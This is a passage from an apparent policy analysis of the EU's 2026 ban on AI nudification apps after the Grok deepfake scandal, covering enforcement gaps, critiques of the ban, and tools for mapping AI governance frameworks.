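| Australia | Investigated the images | Scheme on image-based abuse |

India, Japan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Brazil and California also acted. On 14 January, xAI said it had restricted image editing and had blocked some users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing, but only in places where this was illegal. It did not name those places. Whether a woman in a photograph was protected therefore depended partly on the law where the user was. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures but continued its investigation.

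Existing EU laws still left a gap. The Centre for Future Generations explains that the Digital Services Act applied only because the images spread on X, a very large platform. The Act would not have covered a separate chatbot, just as it does not cover companion apps. The AI Act had rules on labelling synthetic images but did not explicitly ban systems that digitally undress people.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses in the EU's rules. They took effect only after the harm, relied on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material was on small sites, often abroad. They also set no fixed deadline for platforms to remove the images, whereas new American and British rules allow 48 hours.

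Legislators could add a ban quickly through the Digital Omnibus, which was already under negotiation. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected by late February, Ireland supported this approach but asked for careful drafting. On 26 March, the European Parliament adopted a position that included a ban. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

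The ban covers AI systems that providers intend for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems not intended for this if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording. Users break the ban only if they intentionally use a system to make such material.

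The legislators limited the ban on adult images to realistic pictures that show a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so some of the pictures that caused the scandal would fall outside it. Users had often asked Grok to put women in bikinis, and the ban doesn't cover even a realistic picture of this kind if it shows no sexual activity. The woman pictured might still have a claim under data protection law.

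### The first days of enforcement

Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that these sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

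Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it for its content, eight began to undress the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Many sites ask users to tick a box confirming consent, but it is unclear whether this can prevent abuse.

This is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the person in the test picture did not exist. A regulator that used a real photograph without consent would be doing what the ban forbids. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures, or test the sites with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

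Enforcement also needs an authority, and the Austrian Green party complained on the first day that Austria had still not named one (Grüne, 2026). The Act's maximum fine may not worry a small operator much either. Jarovsky notes that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of its two limits. For a site with a turnover of €2 million, that is 7%, or €140,000.

The European Commission is therefore also pressing the companies that lead users to these sites. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* reports that it has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop such apps from spreading. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, so the older law now helps to enforce the new ban. Shultz and colleagues would extend such duties to payment providers, web hosts and domain name registrars.

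### Why legislators moved quickly

The ban took about eleven months from the first investigations to the day it applied, which is unusually fast for the EU. The harm was easy to see and had obvious victims, and nobody could seriously dispute that Grok had made the images. A ban would also cost most businesses very little. Legislators were negotiating a bill that they wanted to pass before August, when the AI Act's high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

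Users also made sexualised images of politicians, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. In October, Shultz and colleagues reported that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in deepfake pornography or were linked to it in some way, such as by a page that put a member's portrait beside a link to a nudification app. Their audit came too late to influence the vote, but some members already had personal experience of the problem, including Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who had been a target of deepfakes and has criticised the slow enforcement.

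EDRi agrees that the harm is serious but criticises how legislators dealt with it. It argues that the yearly review of the AI Act's bans would have allowed proper consultation, and that legislators instead used a popular ban to make a law that weakened other protections look better. It also fears that the ban's broad idea of intimacy could lead companies to remove lawful material, such as sex workers' own content or information on sexual health. The legislators answer in the recitals that the ban is narrow and allows images made with consent.

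EDRi's most important objection is that which gaps close depends on attention from politicians and the media. It points out that the AI Act still allows emotion recognition in policing and migration, and that European companies can export systems they are banned from selling at home. Neither problem has caused a scandal like the one over Grok. Job loss is even less likely to cause one, because it happens gradually and the media can't show jobs that employers never advertised.

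### Matching one framework to another

Some researchers and officials want to find gaps without waiting for a scandal. They can use a "crosswalk", a table that matches one framework's terms to another's. NIST and Singapore's government published one in 2023 for NIST's framework and Singapore's AI testing toolkit. In such a table, NIST's "confabulation" would go next to "hallucination" in the EU's Code of Practice. A row for emotional dependence would have entries for NIST and for China's rules on companion apps, but an empty cell for the EU AI Act.

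Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, describe more ambitious tools. Researchers and officials discussed them in April at a forum involving two think tanks, Brookings in Washington and CEPS in Brussels. The tools come from a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*:

- **The stack** sorts documents by how abstract they are. It grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.
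- **The map** sorts them by subject, such as transparency or accountability.
- **Anchors and hooks** show which documents build on which others.

These tools would help a company that has to follow several frameworks. Participants thought a good map could show that complying with one framework largely satisfies others, which would save duplicated work. The tools are less suited to finding missing risks, because they organise documents rather than harms. The map also takes its subjects from the OECD's principles and the NIST framework, so it may leave out loss of control, as the NIST framework does.

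Governments can also share scientific evidence while writing their own rules. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with the help of more than 100 experts, reviews research on general-purpose AI without recommending policies. It covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, as well as labour markets and human autonomy, which many frameworks barely address. But it dropped the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias, privacy and the environment to concentrate on newer risks.

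### One complete list?

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built their catalogue of risks partly to support a more complete and coordinated approach to AI risk. A drafter with a full list has to decide whether to include each risk, and can't simply overlook one. A shared list would also make it harder for every institution to assume that another is dealing with the same harm.

In September 2026, more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for common standards for the most advanced models and mandatory tests before release. They also proposed exploring a new international institution. They did not ask for a single list of all AI risks, and the common standards would probably leave out most discrimination and job loss.

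One argument against a complete list of risks is that it spreads attention too thinly. Large US companies and groups worried about extinction made roughly this argument about the EU's Code. An inspector with ten days to assess a model against 24 risks would have less than half a day for each. This is a good reason to test some risks more than others, but not to leave any off the list.

The argument about the work of compliance is less clear, because it supports both sides. Some forum participants said that reconciling overlapping rules burdens small organisations and public bodies most. A common list of risks could reduce that work, but a list that turned every risk into a duty would add to it. Participants also warned that harmonised rules might settle at the weakest standard everyone accepts, as the Rome Call arguably did.

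A shared list can also hide disagreement. Participants said the meanings of "safety" and "security" shift. A crosswalk might match "safety" in an American framework to *anquan* in a Chinese one, even though a chatbot that refuses to discuss the killings of 1989 may be safer only by the Chinese standard. A reader could then wrongly conclude that both governments want the same thing. One participant therefore wanted legal rules to be compatible rather than identical, so that real differences in policy stay visible.

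In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports mandatory testing but doubts that a central institution is the best way to organise it. He prefers a model like the internet, where separate bodies handle technical standards and network addresses and coordinate with each other. He worries that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies, and wants many institutions to develop the expertise to challenge both companies and governments.

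A network of this kind could still use a common list to check for gaps. The list would be more useful if each row also listed the law that covers the risk and the authority that enforces it. On 2 December, for example, Austria's row for nudification apps would have listed a law but no authority.
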